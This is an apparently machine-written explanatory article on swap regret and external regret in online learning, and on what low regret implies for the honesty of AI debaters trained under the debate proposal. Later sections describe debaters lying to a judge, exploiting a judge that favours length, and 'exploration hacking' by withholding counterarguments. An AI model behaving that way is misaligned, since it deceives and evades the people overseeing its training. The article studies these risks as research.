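# Swap regret over very large action spaces and the honesty of learned debaters

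## What is swap regret, and how does it differ from ordinary regret?

Swap regret is the extra reward a learner would have earned so far had it followed the best fixed rule of the form "whenever I played this, I should have played that". Ordinary regret, or external regret, is an easier standard because it compares the learner's reward only with what it would have earned by playing a single option throughout. Both come from online learning, the branch of computer science that studies sequences of decisions without assuming anything about how the world behaves. Game theorists also use them, since the kind of regret that players keep low determines the kind of equilibrium they reach. In AI safety, swap regret is relevant to a proposal called debate, in which two AI systems repeatedly argue before a judge during training. Each argument is a decision, so swap regret can measure whether a debater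 would have won more often by consistently replacing certain arguments with others.

### The repeated decision problem

A learner has N actions and plays T rounds. In round t it picks a probability distribution xₜ over the actions, where xₜ(i) is the probability of action i. The environment then reveals a reward rₜ(i) between 0 and 1 for every action, and the learner earns the average reward Σᵢ xₜ(i)·rₜ(i). Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, give the example of driving to work each day, where the actions are the routes and the driver finds out about congestion only after choosing one. The rewards need not follow any pattern, and the environment may even be an opponent who has watched the learner's whole history and sets the rewards to hurt it.

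Against such an opponent, no learner can match the best action in every round. Blum and Mansour prove this with an opponent that gives reward 1 to the action the learner was least likely to choose and 0 to all the others. The learner chooses that action with probability at most 1/N, so its expected reward is at most 1/N per round, while always choosing the best action would earn 1. Regret theory therefore compares the learner with simple fixed alternatives, and the kinds of regret differ only in which alternatives count.

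### External, internal and swap regret

For external regret the alternatives are the N single actions:

External regret = maxⱼ (1/T) Σₜ [ rₜ(j) − Σᵢ xₜ(i)·rₜ(i) ]

This is the average reward of the best fixed action in hindsight, minus what the learner actually earned per round.

Internal regret is the gain from replacing one action with another and leaving all other actions unchanged. Blum and Mansour give the example of an investor who hears that "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead".

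Internal regret = maxᵢ,ⱼ (1/T) Σₜ xₜ(i)·[ rₜ(j) − rₜ(i) ]

The factor xₜ(i) means that a round counts only to the extent that the learner played action i in it.

Swap regret allows replacements for all actions at once. A swap function π assigns to every action i an action π(i) to play in its place, possibly i itself:

Swap regret = max over π of (1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ xₜ(i)·[ rₜ(π(i)) − rₜ(i) ]

One can choose each action's replacement independently, and so find the best swap function action by action. Swap regret therefore equals the sum of the gains from each action's best replacement.

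With three actions, there are 3 ways to play one action throughout, 6 ways to replace a single action with another, and 27 swap functions. With N actions, the counts are N, N(N − 1) and N^N. Playing one action throughout is a swap function that maps every action to that one, and a single replacement is also a swap function, so swap regret is never smaller than external or internal regret. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats all three as cases of Φ-regret, the gain from the best rule in a chosen set Φ of replacement rules. The choice of Φ matters in practice when the full set of swap functions is too large to handle.

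Internal regret is a weak measure when there are many actions. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 in every round while the rest give nothing, and the learner always spreads its probability evenly over all of them. Its expected reward is 0.001 per round. Moving the probability of any one bad action to the good one adds only another 0.001, so its internal regret is tiny, although its external and swap regret are both 0.999. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, point out more generally that uniform play over N actions has internal regret of at most 1/N whatever the rewards are. They also warn that the literature uses the names loosely, and that several older papers use "internal regret" for something close to swap regret as defined here.

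### The forecaster who says 70%

Swap regret came out of the study of weather forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, for each chance of rain they announce, it rains on about that share of the days they announce it. Peng and Rubinstein describe miscalibration as a form of regret, in which a forecaster who announced π on days when it rained a fraction ρ of the time regrets not having swapped π for ρ.

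Suppose a forecaster says 70% on a set of days, and it rains on 40% of them. The actions are the 101 whole percentages from 0% to 100%, and the reward for a forecast q is 1 − (q − y)², where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The forecaster earns 0.67 on average on those days, but would have earned 0.76 by saying 40% instead. The gain of 0.09 is the square of the difference between 0.7 and 0.4.

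Now suppose those days make up half of the year, and on the other half the forecaster says 90% and it rains on 90% of them. The average reward over the year is 0.79. The best single forecast for the whole year, 65%, would have averaged only about 0.77. External regret is therefore slightly below zero, and by that standard the forecaster did fine. Swap regret is 0.045, because the rule "say 40% whenever you said 70%" would have raised the average reward by 0.09 on half of the days.

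Under this reward, swap regret equals, apart from rounding, the calibration score that Foster and Vohra (2011) define in *Calibration*. This score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the share of days with that forecast on which it rained, weighted by how often the forecaster used each forecast. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster who may randomise can come as close to calibration as one likes on any sequence of weather. A forecaster who may not randomise has no such guarantee, because an opponent who controls the weather could send rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and every forecast would then be badly off.

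Calibration is also a fairly weak property. Foster and Vohra point out that if wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, and so is one who correctly says 0% or 100% each day. A swap function depends only on the learner's own action, and the first forecaster's action never changes. So a learner without swap regret has used all the information in its own choices, but it may have missed an obvious pattern in the world.

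### Where play settles when everyone learns

When several players learn at once, each one's rewards depend on what the others do. Let μ be the joint distribution of their play, which gives the fraction of the T rounds in which each combination of actions occurs. Suppose a mediator draws a combination from μ and tells each player only its own action. Let u(a, b) be a player's reward when it plays a and the others play b.

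The pattern μ is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains more than ε by ignoring the mediator and committing in advance to some fixed action d:

E[ u(d, b) ] ≤ E[ u(a, b) ] + ε, for every player and every d

It is an ε-correlated equilibrium if no player gains more than ε by deviating even after hearing its part, whatever swap function π it uses:

E[ u(π(a), b) ] ≤ E[ u(a, b) ] + ε, for every player and every π

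Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023) explain in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* why the difference matters. The action recommended to a player may reveal information about what the others are doing, and in a coarse correlated equilibrium the player may be able to gain by using that information. In a small game invented to illustrate this, a city opens either its north bridge or its south bridge each morning, and a driver picks a route. The city's reward is always the same, so only the driver could gain by deviating. The driver's rewards are as follows.

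| Driver's route | North bridge open | South bridge open |
|---|---|---|
| North road | 0.6 | 0 |
| South road | 0 | 0.6 |
| River lane | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the north bridge is open on half of the mornings and the driver takes the north road, and on the other half the south bridge is open and the driver takes the south road. The driver averages 0.6. Committing to the north road or the south road would average 0.3, and committing to the river lane would average 0.5, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a driver who is told to take the north road can infer that the north bridge is open, and on those mornings the river lane yields 1. Replacing the north road with the river lane gains 0.4 on half of the mornings, or 0.2 on average, so the pattern is far from a correlated equilibrium.

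Regret connects to equilibrium almost by definition, because the two inequalities become bounds on each player's average regret when μ is the actual history of play. The joint pattern of play is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium if every player has external regret of at most ε, and an ε-correlated equilibrium if every player has swap regret of at most ε. The players need no mediator and need not know each other's rewards. Both results concern the pattern over the whole history, and play in the last round may differ greatly from it.

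### Scoring a distribution or a sampled action

The formulas above compute regret from the learner's whole distribution xₜ. Dagan and colleagues use this distributional setting, as do Peng and Rubinstein. The alternative is to draw one action from xₜ in each round and compute regret from the drawn actions alone. The two regret values can differ greatly.

The same learner behavior can give different swap regret depending on whether we count only the actions drawn or the probabilities assigned to all actions. Suppose there are 1,000 actions and 100 rounds, and a fair coin decides, separately for each action and each round, whether the reward is 1 or 0. A learner that spreads its probability evenly expects to earn 0.5 per round, and no learner could expect more. If only the drawn actions count, nearly all of the 100 draws are different actions, so each can be replaced in hindsight with one that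 paid in that round. The swap regret is then about 0.5 per round. In the distributional setting, every action has some weight in all 100 rounds, so its replacement has to do well over all of them. The luckiest of the 1,000 actions pays in roughly 66 rounds, so the swap regret is about 0.16 per round.

When swap regret is measured on the actions a learner samples, an opponent who reacts to each draw can force the number of rounds needed for low regret to grow roughly in proportion to N, the number of actions. The learner can avoid this limit if regret is measured on its distribution over actions instead and it tolerates a fixed amount of regret.

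### How fast external regret falls

External regret is easy to keep low. The classical method, exponential weights, gives each action a weight exp(η·G), where G is the action's total reward so far and η is a small step size. It then plays each action with probability proportional to its weight.

The analysis follows the sum of all weights. It starts at N, and after T rounds it is at least as large as the weight of the best action. In any one round it grows by a factor of at most exp(η·g + η²/8), where g is the learner's own reward in that round; this step uses a standard inequality due to Hoeffding. Comparing the start with the end shows that the best action's total exceeds the learner's by at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The choice η = √(8 ln N / T) makes this bound as small as possible, and division by T gives

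External regret ≤ √( ln N / (2T) )

So external regret falls to ε after about ln N / (2ε²) rounds. Blum and Mansour analyse close relatives of this method and get a looser bound, equivalent to 4 ln N / ε² rounds, which depends on N and ε in the same way. With ε = 0.1, the sharper formula gives about 345 rounds for 1,000 actions and about 690 for a million. Halving ε quadruples the number of rounds.

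The logarithm in the regret bound is necessary. Blum and Mansour give an example in which a random half of the actions receive a reward of 1 in the first round, a random half of those receive it again in the second, and so on. All other actions receive 0. If the game ends before log₂ N rounds, some action has received 1 in every round, but no learner can expect more than 0.5 per round.

### Debate as a repeated game

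Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. One might say that a holiday in Bali is out because the passport will not arrive in time, and the other might reply that an expedited service takes two weeks. A human judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Only one side can win, so the game is zero-sum. The system trains by playing repeatedly against copies of itself, with the verdict as the reward. The proposal relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

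Chen and colleagues treat debate as a repeated game of the kind described above. Each action is a whole text, and the number of actions is N = 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the response and can be in the hundreds or thousands. For n = 1,000, the natural logarithm of N is only about 693, so the formula for external regret gives about 35,000 rounds at ε = 0.1, which is not an unreasonable amount of training. But the plain form of exponential weights is infeasible to run, because it keeps a separate weight for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts.

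## What would no swap regret tell us about a debater's honesty?

A debater with no swap regret could not have earned more reward from the judge by applying any fixed rule for rewriting its arguments, whether the rule replaces lies with truths or truths with lies. Low swap regret therefore limits lying only where the judge's rewards favour honest arguments.

### Conditional honesty

Suppose that each of a debater's N arguments is either honest or dishonest. For each argument i, let gᵢ be the average gain per round from the best replacement of that argument alone:

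gᵢ = maxⱼ (1/T) Σₜ xₜ(i)·[ rₜ(j) − rₜ(i) ]

No gᵢ is negative, because an argument may replace itself. Swap regret is the sum of all these gains, and one can add them up separately for the two kinds of argument:

Swap regret = (sum of gᵢ over honest arguments) + (sum of gᵢ over dishonest arguments)

If swap regret is at most ε, each of the two sums is also at most ε. The bound on the honest sum is called conditional honesty here, which is not an established term. It means that on the rounds where the debater argues for a true claim, no fixed replacement would have gained it more than ε in total. This property follows from the definition of swap regret alone.

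The limit on the dishonest sum has the same form. On the rounds where the debater argues a falsehood, no fixed replacement, true or false, would have earned it more. The calculation doesn't use the labels, so exchanging them would leave swap regret unchanged. A debater can therefore have zero swap regret whether it always tells the truth or always lies.

Conditional honesty is also weaker for a debater that seldom tells the truth, because ε is an average over all rounds. If honest arguments make up 5% of play and ε is 0.01, the debater could still have gained up to 0.2 per honest round by replacing them.

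Sorting arguments into honest and dishonest ones is a simplification. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater who makes only correct claims still chooses which ones to present, in what order, and how to frame them. The debater can use these choices to influence what the judge learns beyond the verdict. The choices don't affect swap regret as long as the alternatives earn the same reward.

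### A game of dominated lies

In the following game, a debater chooses among two honest arguments, T1 and T2, and two dishonest ones, L1 and L2, while the other player simultaneously chooses c1 or c2. One can think of the numbers as topics, where an argument on the wrong topic earns little. The debater's rewards are as follows.

| Debater's argument | Other player chooses c1 | Other player chooses c2 |
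|---|---|---|
| T1 (honest) | 1 | 0.1 |
| T2 (honest) | 0.1 | 1 |
| L1 (dishonest) | 0.9 | 0 |
| L2 (dishonest) | 0 | 0.9 |

The other player earns 1 when the numbers match and 0 otherwise. T1 earns 0.1 more than L1, and T2 earns 0.1 more than L2, whatever the other player chooses. Both lies are therefore strictly dominated, meaning that for each lie some other action always earns more.

Suppose play now alternates between (L1, c1) and (L2, c2). The debater lies and earns 0.9 in every round. If it had argued T1 throughout, it would have earned 1 in half of the rounds and 0.1 in the other half, for an average of 0.55. Arguing T2 throughout would have earned the same average, and repeating either lie would have averaged only 0.45. The debater's external regret is therefore 0.55 − 0.9 = −0.35. The other player earns the maximum of 1 in every round, so the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium,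 even though the debater plays only dominated lies.

Its swap regret is 0.1, because the rule "argue T1 whenever you argued L1, and T2 whenever you argued L2" would have earned 1 in every round. External regret does not capture this gain because a debater who sticks to one argument is on the wrong topic half of the time, which loses far more than the 0.1 that honesty adds. A swap function keeps the debater on topic because the debater argues L1 only in rounds when the other player chooses c1.

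The debater never lies in any correlated equilibrium of this game. If the debater argues L1 in a fraction q of the rounds, replacing it with T1 gains 0.1q, whatever the other player does in those rounds. No such gain is possible in an exact correlated equilibrium, so q must be zero, and the same holds for L2. Alternating between (T1, c1) and (T2, c2) is a correlated equilibrium in which the debater earns 1.

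The numbers in this game are invented, but *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) describes a similar game in which two players try to coordinate on A or on B. Each player also has a penalized duplicate of each action, which is therefore strictly dominated. The players can spend half of the rounds on the duplicates of A and half on the duplicates of B, and this is still a coarse correlated equilibrium as long as the penalty is at most 0.5.

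### Would real learners end up there?

Two learners can settle into the pattern of lies and still have low external regret against any opponent. Suppose each follows the alternating script until the other deviates, then switches permanently to exponential weights. No fixed action would have done noticeably better while both follow the script, and exponential weights keeps external regret low after a deviation.

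*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for more natural games, such as games where drivers share congested roads. It constructs learners whose average external regret shrinks very quickly, in proportion to 1/T, while every player uses a strictly dominated action in every round.

These learners are contrived, and the usual algorithms behave better. Under exponential weights, the probability of L1 relative to T1 after t rounds is exp(−0.1·η·t), because T1 earns 0.1 more in every round. With four arguments and 10,000 rounds, the step size η from the previous section is about 0.033, so after 1,000 rounds the debater argues L1 less than 4% as often as T1. By the end it has almost stopped arguing L1. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that a large class of standard learning rules for two-player games also abandons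 strictly dominated actions.

In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) find the same contrast in a market where two sellers repeatedly set prices. They prove that some learners with vanishing external regret can hold prices arbitrarily far above the competitive level. But in their simulations of exponential weights and another standard algorithm, prices fell to the competitive level.

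So low external regret alone does not rule out dominated lies, though a particular algorithm may. This matters when we know how well a debater has done but not which learning rule trained it. Nisan and Zerah also discuss Q-learning, which values an action by its immediate reward plus the future rewards it leads to. Earlier simulations had found that Q-learning sellers usually collude. Nisan and Zerah explain that such a seller can learn to avoid a price cut that would raise its profit now but set off price competition later. A debater trained this way could likewise accept a lower reward in some rounds to influence its opponent's later behaviour, and so keep using dominated arguments.

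### How much lying can low swap regret leave?

A learner's swap regret never reaches exactly zero in practice, so we need to know how much a debater can lie while its swap regret is small. The answer below follows from the definitions, but the derivation is not from a published paper.

Suppose that every dishonest argument i has an honest replacement h(i) that would have earned at least γ more, on average over the rounds in which the debater used i. The number γ is the honesty margin. Each round again counts in proportion to the probability of i:

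Σₜ xₜ(i)·[ rₜ(h(i)) − rₜ(i) ] ≥ γ · Σₜ xₜ(i)

Let q be the share of dishonest arguments in the debater's play over all T rounds. Consider the swap function that replaces every dishonest argument i with h(i) and leaves the honest arguments alone. Adding up the inequality over all dishonest arguments and dividing by T shows that this swap function gains at least γ·q per round. Swap regret is the gain from the best swap function, so it is at least as large. If swap regret is at most ε, then γ·q ≤ ε, and therefore

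q ≤ ε/γ

In the four-argument game, γ is 0.1. The debater that alternates between lies has a swap regret of 0.1, so the bound on how often it lies is 100%, and it does lie in every round. If the debater lies in a tenth of the rounds and tells the truth in the rest, always on the right topic, its swap regret is 0.01 and the bound is 10%, which again equals how often it lies. No better bound in terms of ε and γ alone is possible.

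The table gives the largest share of dishonest arguments for some other values.

| Swap regret ε | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 50% | no limit |
| 0.01 | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |

When ε is at least γ, the bound is at least 100%, so the debater may lie in every round. This is a serious restriction if the judge rewards truth only slightly more than falsehood. Suppose the reward is the chance of winning, and an honest argument wins 2 more debates in 100 than the lie it replaces. Guaranteeing that lies make up at most 5% of play then requires a swap regret of at most 0.001. The known methods that avoid a polynomial dependence on the number of actions need a number of rounds that grows exponentially in 1/ε.

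The bound does not depend on N, the number of arguments, so it suits debaters that produce text. Internal regret would not give the same protection, because it is weak when there are many actions. If the four-argument game had 1,000 topics, with one truth and one lie for each, and play cycled through the lies on matching topics, internal regret would be 0.0001, while swap regret would still be 0.1.

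Nisan and Zerah prove a similar theorem. They call an action empirically dominated if another single action has earned more in almost every round so far. If the better action always wins by some minimum amount, a learner whose swap regret goes to zero will in the long run almost never use an empirically dominated action. Their result applies to what the learner knew at the time it acted, which makes it harder to prove. But it concerns the long run, and its proof involves the number of actions. The ε/γ bound applies after any number of rounds and requires only that the honest replacement be better on average in the rounds where the debater used the lie.

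The margin has to hold even for the most persuasive lie. If some lies have no honest replacement that earns at least γ more, the bound doesn't cover them, so it places no limit on how often the debater uses them. A learner that drops whatever earns less will tend to keep the lies that are hardest to beat. But it can't get around the bound by replacing a covered lie with a better covered lie, because the better lie also has an honest replacement that would have earned at least γ more.

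The bound is also an average over the whole run, so the lies need not be spread evenly. If it allows lies in 5% of 10,000 rounds, all 500 could come at the end, just before someone deploys the debater. Low swap regret does not force play to settle down. Piliouras and colleagues construct a game with six players and two actions each in which play stays chaotic forever, even though every player's average swap regret shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

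### Permanent dishonesty without regret

The ε/γ bound depends on a positive honesty margin, which low swap regret does not produce. For example, in a game where two players each choose between honesty and dishonesty, each might earn 1 if both are honest, 0.8 if both are dishonest, and 0 if they choose differently.

Suppose both players are dishonest in every round. The only swap that matters replaces dishonesty with honesty. But regret is calculated with the other player's behaviour held fixed, so an honest player would have faced a dishonest one and earned 0 instead of 0.8. Both players therefore have zero swap regret. Permanent dishonesty is a correlated equilibrium and also a Nash equilibrium, since each player's action is a best reply to the other's. Both players would be better off if they became honest together, but no measure of one player's regret includes joint changes.

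Permanent honesty has zero swap regret in this game too, and whether the players end up honest or dishonest can depend on where they start. If the other player is honest with probability p, honesty earns p and dishonesty earns 0.8·(1 − p), so honesty earns more only when p is above 4/9, or about 44%. Two exponential-weights learners will move towards honesty if both start out 50% honest, and towards dishonesty if both start out 40% honest.

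Rewards of this kind arise when nobody can check the answers and payment depends on agreement. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies ways of paying people for reports by comparing them with other people's. In one popular scheme, Alice and Bob each receive a private signal of 0 or 1 on every task and report either 0 or 1. Alice gains a point if her report matches Bob's on the same task, and loses a point if it matches Bob's on the previous task. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium. But if both always report the opposite of what they saw, their reports match in the same cases as before, so every payment stays the same.

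Feng and colleagues confirm that this joint flipping is also an equilibrium. Each person uses one strategy throughout, so swap regret equals external regret, and neither person can expect to gain by changing strategy alone. Consistent lying therefore has no swap regret in expectation, and its payoff is as high as that of telling the truth. Feng and colleagues note that no one can tell the two outcomes apart without extra information, and they count both as success.

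They also prove, more generally, that for any scheme of this type whose payments depend on a fixed number of recent reports, some learners with no external regret never settle on truthful reporting or on joint flipping. In the proof, Alice and Bob agree on a sequence of reports that ignores their signals.

Unlike the debate game of Irving and colleagues, this example and the four-argument game are not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the two players cannot both profit from dishonesty. But the judge can still reward lies, in which case the debater who tells them earns more at the other's expense.

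### Where the honesty margin comes from

A debater with low swap regret responds well to whatever the judge rewards, so low swap regret adds no incentive to be honest beyond those the judge provides. The ε/γ bound can be derived just as well with "honest" and "dishonest" exchanged. If every honest argument has a dishonest replacement that would have earned at least γ more, then honest arguments make up at most ε/γ of play. With a judge who consistently prefers lies, reducing swap regret would make the debater less honest.

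*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives a practical example of a judge that rewards the wrong thing. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI model provides the feedback. In preliminary experiments without limits on the critic's turn, the critic soon dominated the game with long-winded output because the judge favoured length. The researchers think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. With such a judge, replacing an argument with a longer one increases the debater's reward, so a debater with low swap regret would already have made most such replacements.

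Irving and colleagues hoped that in every Nash equilibrium of debate both systems would try to tell the truth, as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. In terms of regret, their hope is that the opponent's replies and the judge's verdict together produce a positive honesty margin. A scoring rule in the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* shows how easily that margin can disappear. A player earns 1 point for a reply that appears to defeat the previous argument, and the player who made that argument loses 2. Suppose the opponent has just lied. Conceding earns nothing. An honest refutation earns 1 point, but the player loses 2 if the opponent then finds a false reply that convinces the judge. If that happens with probability p, and we ignore later exchanges, refuting the lie earns 1 − 2p on average, which is more than conceding earns only if p is below one half.

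In the comments on the essay, Rohin considers the worst case, in which every argument, true or false, has a reply that convinces the judge. The players then cannot tell honest arguments from dishonest ones from the game's outcomes. Rohin concludes that no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts could make honesty the only equilibrium. The essay's author accepts this for sufficiently capable players, but suggests that convincing false replies may be much harder to find during training than honest ones. If so, the honesty margin could be positive for debaters of limited ability and shrink as they improve.

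The rules of the debate can help by rewarding honesty against a wider range of opponents. In the game with rewards of 1 and 0.8, honesty is an equilibrium, but it earns nothing against a dishonest opponent, where dishonesty would earn 0.8. If a protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy, honesty does at least as well as any alternative whatever the opponent does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol with worst-case guarantees for a dominant-strategy equilibrium. An earlier design, prover-estimator debate, offers only average-case guarantees for a weaker kind of equilibrium. Even dominance ensures only that the margin is not negative, so if a lie earns exactly as much as the truth, a debater with zero swap regret may still choose the lie every time.

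## When does swap regret add anything to ordinary regret in an oversight game?

When two debaters play an exactly zero-sum game, low external regret already brings their average play close to minimax play, in which each debater gets the most it can guarantee against any opponent. Swap regret matters mainly when the rewards are not zero-sum, when there are more than two learners, or when an opponent in such a game plans ahead. It can also help play settle during training, which matters because developers usually deploy one policy rather than an average of many.

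### Two debaters and one winner

Let u(x, y) be the first debater's chance of winning when the debaters draw their arguments from the distributions x and y. The second debater wins otherwise. Let x̄ and ȳ be their average distributions over the whole run, and let U be the first debater's average reward. If their external regrets are at most ε₁ and ε₂, then

u(x, ȳ) ≤ U + ε₁, for every x

u(x̄, y) ≥ U − ε₂, for every y

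Setting y = ȳ in the second line and combining it with the first shows that the first debater can gain at most ε₁ + ε₂ by changing strategy against ȳ. The same argument works for the second debater. The two averages therefore form an approximate Nash equilibrium, a result that *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) also derives for self-play.

These inequalities even limit dominated lies, which low external regret could not do in the four-argument game, where the rewards were not zero-sum. Suppose that each lie has an honest replacement that wins at least γ more often against the opponent's average play. If lies make up a share q of the first debater's play, replacing them all gains at least γ·q against ȳ, so

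q ≤ (ε₁ + ε₂)/γ

This bound follows from the definitions and is not from a published paper. If both debaters have regret 0.01 and the margin is 0.1, it allows lies in up to 20% of play, while a swap regret of 0.01 would allow up to 10%. It also requires low regret from both debaters, whereas the swap-regret bound requires it only from the debater whose honesty is in question.

Debate training can easily stop being zero-sum. Under the scoring rule in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, for example, a successful reply lowers the other player's score by more than it raises the replier's. A penalty for long answers also makes the total reward vary, since both debaters can avoid it by being brief. If the judge also learns during training, there are three learners, and the zero-sum result no longer applies. Low swap regret still brings play towards a correlated equilibrium, but *Uncoupled Learning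 Dynamics with O(log T) Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games* (2022) points out that the speed depends on the player with the largest swap regret, so one slow learner can slow convergence for the whole group.

### An opponent who plans ahead

An opponent who knows how the learner adapts can choose current arguments to influence the learner's later replies. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) ask how much such an opponent can gain.

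The benchmark for the planner's earnings is the Stackelberg value, the most the planner could earn in a single round if it announced a mixture of actions in advance and the learner then chose its best reply. Under mild assumptions, a planner can get arbitrarily close to this value against any learner with vanishing external regret by repeating a suitable mixture. In some games it can earn considerably more.

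Deng and colleagues show this with the following game. The payoffs here are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each cell gives the planner's reward first and the learner's second. The value 0.51 stands for a reward slightly above 0.5.

| Planner's action | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.5, 0.51 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Bottom | 0.5, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0.5 |

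The planner would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the planner announces that it will play Bottom with probability above one half, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the planner earns nothing. If that probability is one half or less, no reply gives the planner more than 0.5, so the Stackelberg value is 0.5.

Now suppose the planner plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500 rounds, against a learner that always chooses the action with the highest total reward so far. The learner plays Left in the first half, which ends with totals of 255 for Left, 250 for Right and 0 for Mid. Right overtakes Left 10 rounds after the planner switches to Bottom. Mid now earns 1 per round and Right only 0.5, but Mid starts 250 behind and doesn't catch up until the end. The learner therefore plays Right for about 490 rounds, and the planner earns 1 in each of them. Over the whole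 run the planner averages 0.745 per round.

The learner averages 0.5, the same as it would have earned by always playing Mid or always playing Right, so its external regret is zero. Its swap regret is 0.245, because switching to Mid whenever it played Right would have earned it an extra 0.5 in 490 of the 1,000 rounds.

This plan works against any mean-based learner, which is one that gives very little probability to an action whose total reward has fallen clearly behind. Exponential weights is also mean-based, but the plan needs more rounds to work against it because it hardly distinguishes Left from Right at first. Over a million rounds, the plan would still earn the planner about 0.73 per round.

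We can read the example as a debate, though it wasn't written as one. The planner is a debater who makes sound arguments (Top) or flawed ones (Bottom), and the learner is a critic who can endorse the argument (Left), search it for flaws (Mid) or give a noncommittal reply (Right). The debater argues soundly for the first half of training, so searching for flaws accumulates a low score. Then the debater switches to flawed arguments. Searching would now score well, but its total is still so low that the critic keeps giving noncommittal replies almost until the end, and checking only the critic's external regret would not reveal the problem.

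### Why low swap regret limits the planner

Deng and colleagues prove that a planner facing a no-swap-regret learner cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value, apart from a term that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. If the learner has low swap regret and often plays Right, Right must be close to a best reply to the planner's average mixture in the rounds where the learner played it. The planner could have announced that mixture in advance and received the same reply, so it cannot have earned much more than the Stackelberg value in those rounds. The same reasoning applies to Left and Mid.

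Suppose that in the game above the learner plays Right in a share w of the rounds, and the planner plays Bottom in a share p of those. Those rounds add p·w to the planner's average payoff, and the learner would have raised its own average by (p − 0.5)·w by playing Mid in them instead. The planner earns 0.5 when the learner plays Left and nothing when it plays Mid, so its average can exceed 0.5 by at most the learner's swap regret. A critic with a swap regret of 0.01 would hold the debater to at most 0.51.

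But the cap doesn't make the debater honest. A debater who randomly makes flawed arguments half the time still earns 0.5 if the critic always plays Right, and no swap would raise the critic's expected payoff.

A learner must take account of the order of events to get this protection. Paes Leme, Piliouras and Schneider (2024) prove in *Convergence of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in Self-Play* that a learning rule cannot guarantee vanishing swap regret in every game if its choices do not depend on the order of the opponent's past actions. Exponential weights is such a rule because it uses only total rewards. In the example, alternating Top and Bottom would have produced the same totals after 1,000 rounds, but the planner could not have profited from the critic's outdated record.

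Planning matters much less in a zero-sum game. Deng and colleagues show that vanishing external regret is enough to limit the planner to the Stackelberg value, which here equals the minimax value. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, add that the planner can do nearly as well as possible in these games by best-responding to the learner's current distribution in each round. The learner's regret bound limits both what this method earns above the minimax value and what any better plan could add.

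They prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal plan against a mean-based learner in every game that is not zero-sum. This gives a critic little protection, because the result concerns the hardest games and nearly optimal plans. The two-phase plan above is easy to find and already earns almost 50% more than the Stackelberg value.

### Would a debater want to keep its regret low?

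Low swap regret protects a learner from exploitation, but a player can sometimes earn more by giving it up. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) gives an example with four actions per player. With rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, the first player can average up to 0.8 against some learners with no external regret, but at most 0.67 against any learner with no swap regret. If both players have no swap regret, the first player earns nothing.

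The first player has one action that is at least as good as its others whatever the opponent does, but it earns zero from that action when the opponent replies optimally. If it commits to a mixture of this action and two worse ones, the opponent's best reply changes and the first player can earn close to 0.67. Swap regret does not count this gain because it is calculated with the opponent's replies held fixed.

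Brown and colleagues prove that this kind of incentive is common. In almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which each player uses a single action), at least one of two no-swap-regret learners could do better by committing to its Stackelberg strategy. Zero-sum games are an exception. So if debate rewards are not zero-sum, training a debater to maximise its reward over many rounds may push it away from low swap regret.

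A debater might also avoid some highly rewarded strategies so that training does not reinforce them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) discusses this behavior, called exploration hacking. For example, a debater might withhold good counterarguments that it doesn't want people to know about. If those counterarguments are among its actions, the debater has high regret, since using them would have earned more reward. But detecting that regret requires finding the counterarguments it withheld.

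### When self-play settles down

Irving and colleagues proposed training a debater against copies of itself. Swap regret can help in this setting even when the game is zero-sum. Low external regret brings average play close to equilibrium, but the policies may keep changing.

Suppose two copies play rock-paper-scissors and always choose the same move, with each move coming up in a third of the rounds. Each copy's average play is the equilibrium mixture, and neither would have gained by repeating one move throughout, so neither has external regret. But a copy that replaced rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock would have won every round, so swap regret is very high.

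Paes Leme and colleagues prove that low swap regret rules out such patterns in almost all symmetric zero-sum games if both players run the same no-swap-regret algorithm from the same starting point. Their play is then close to a Nash equilibrium in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. A game is symmetric if both players have the same actions and exchanging their roles exchanges their rewards.

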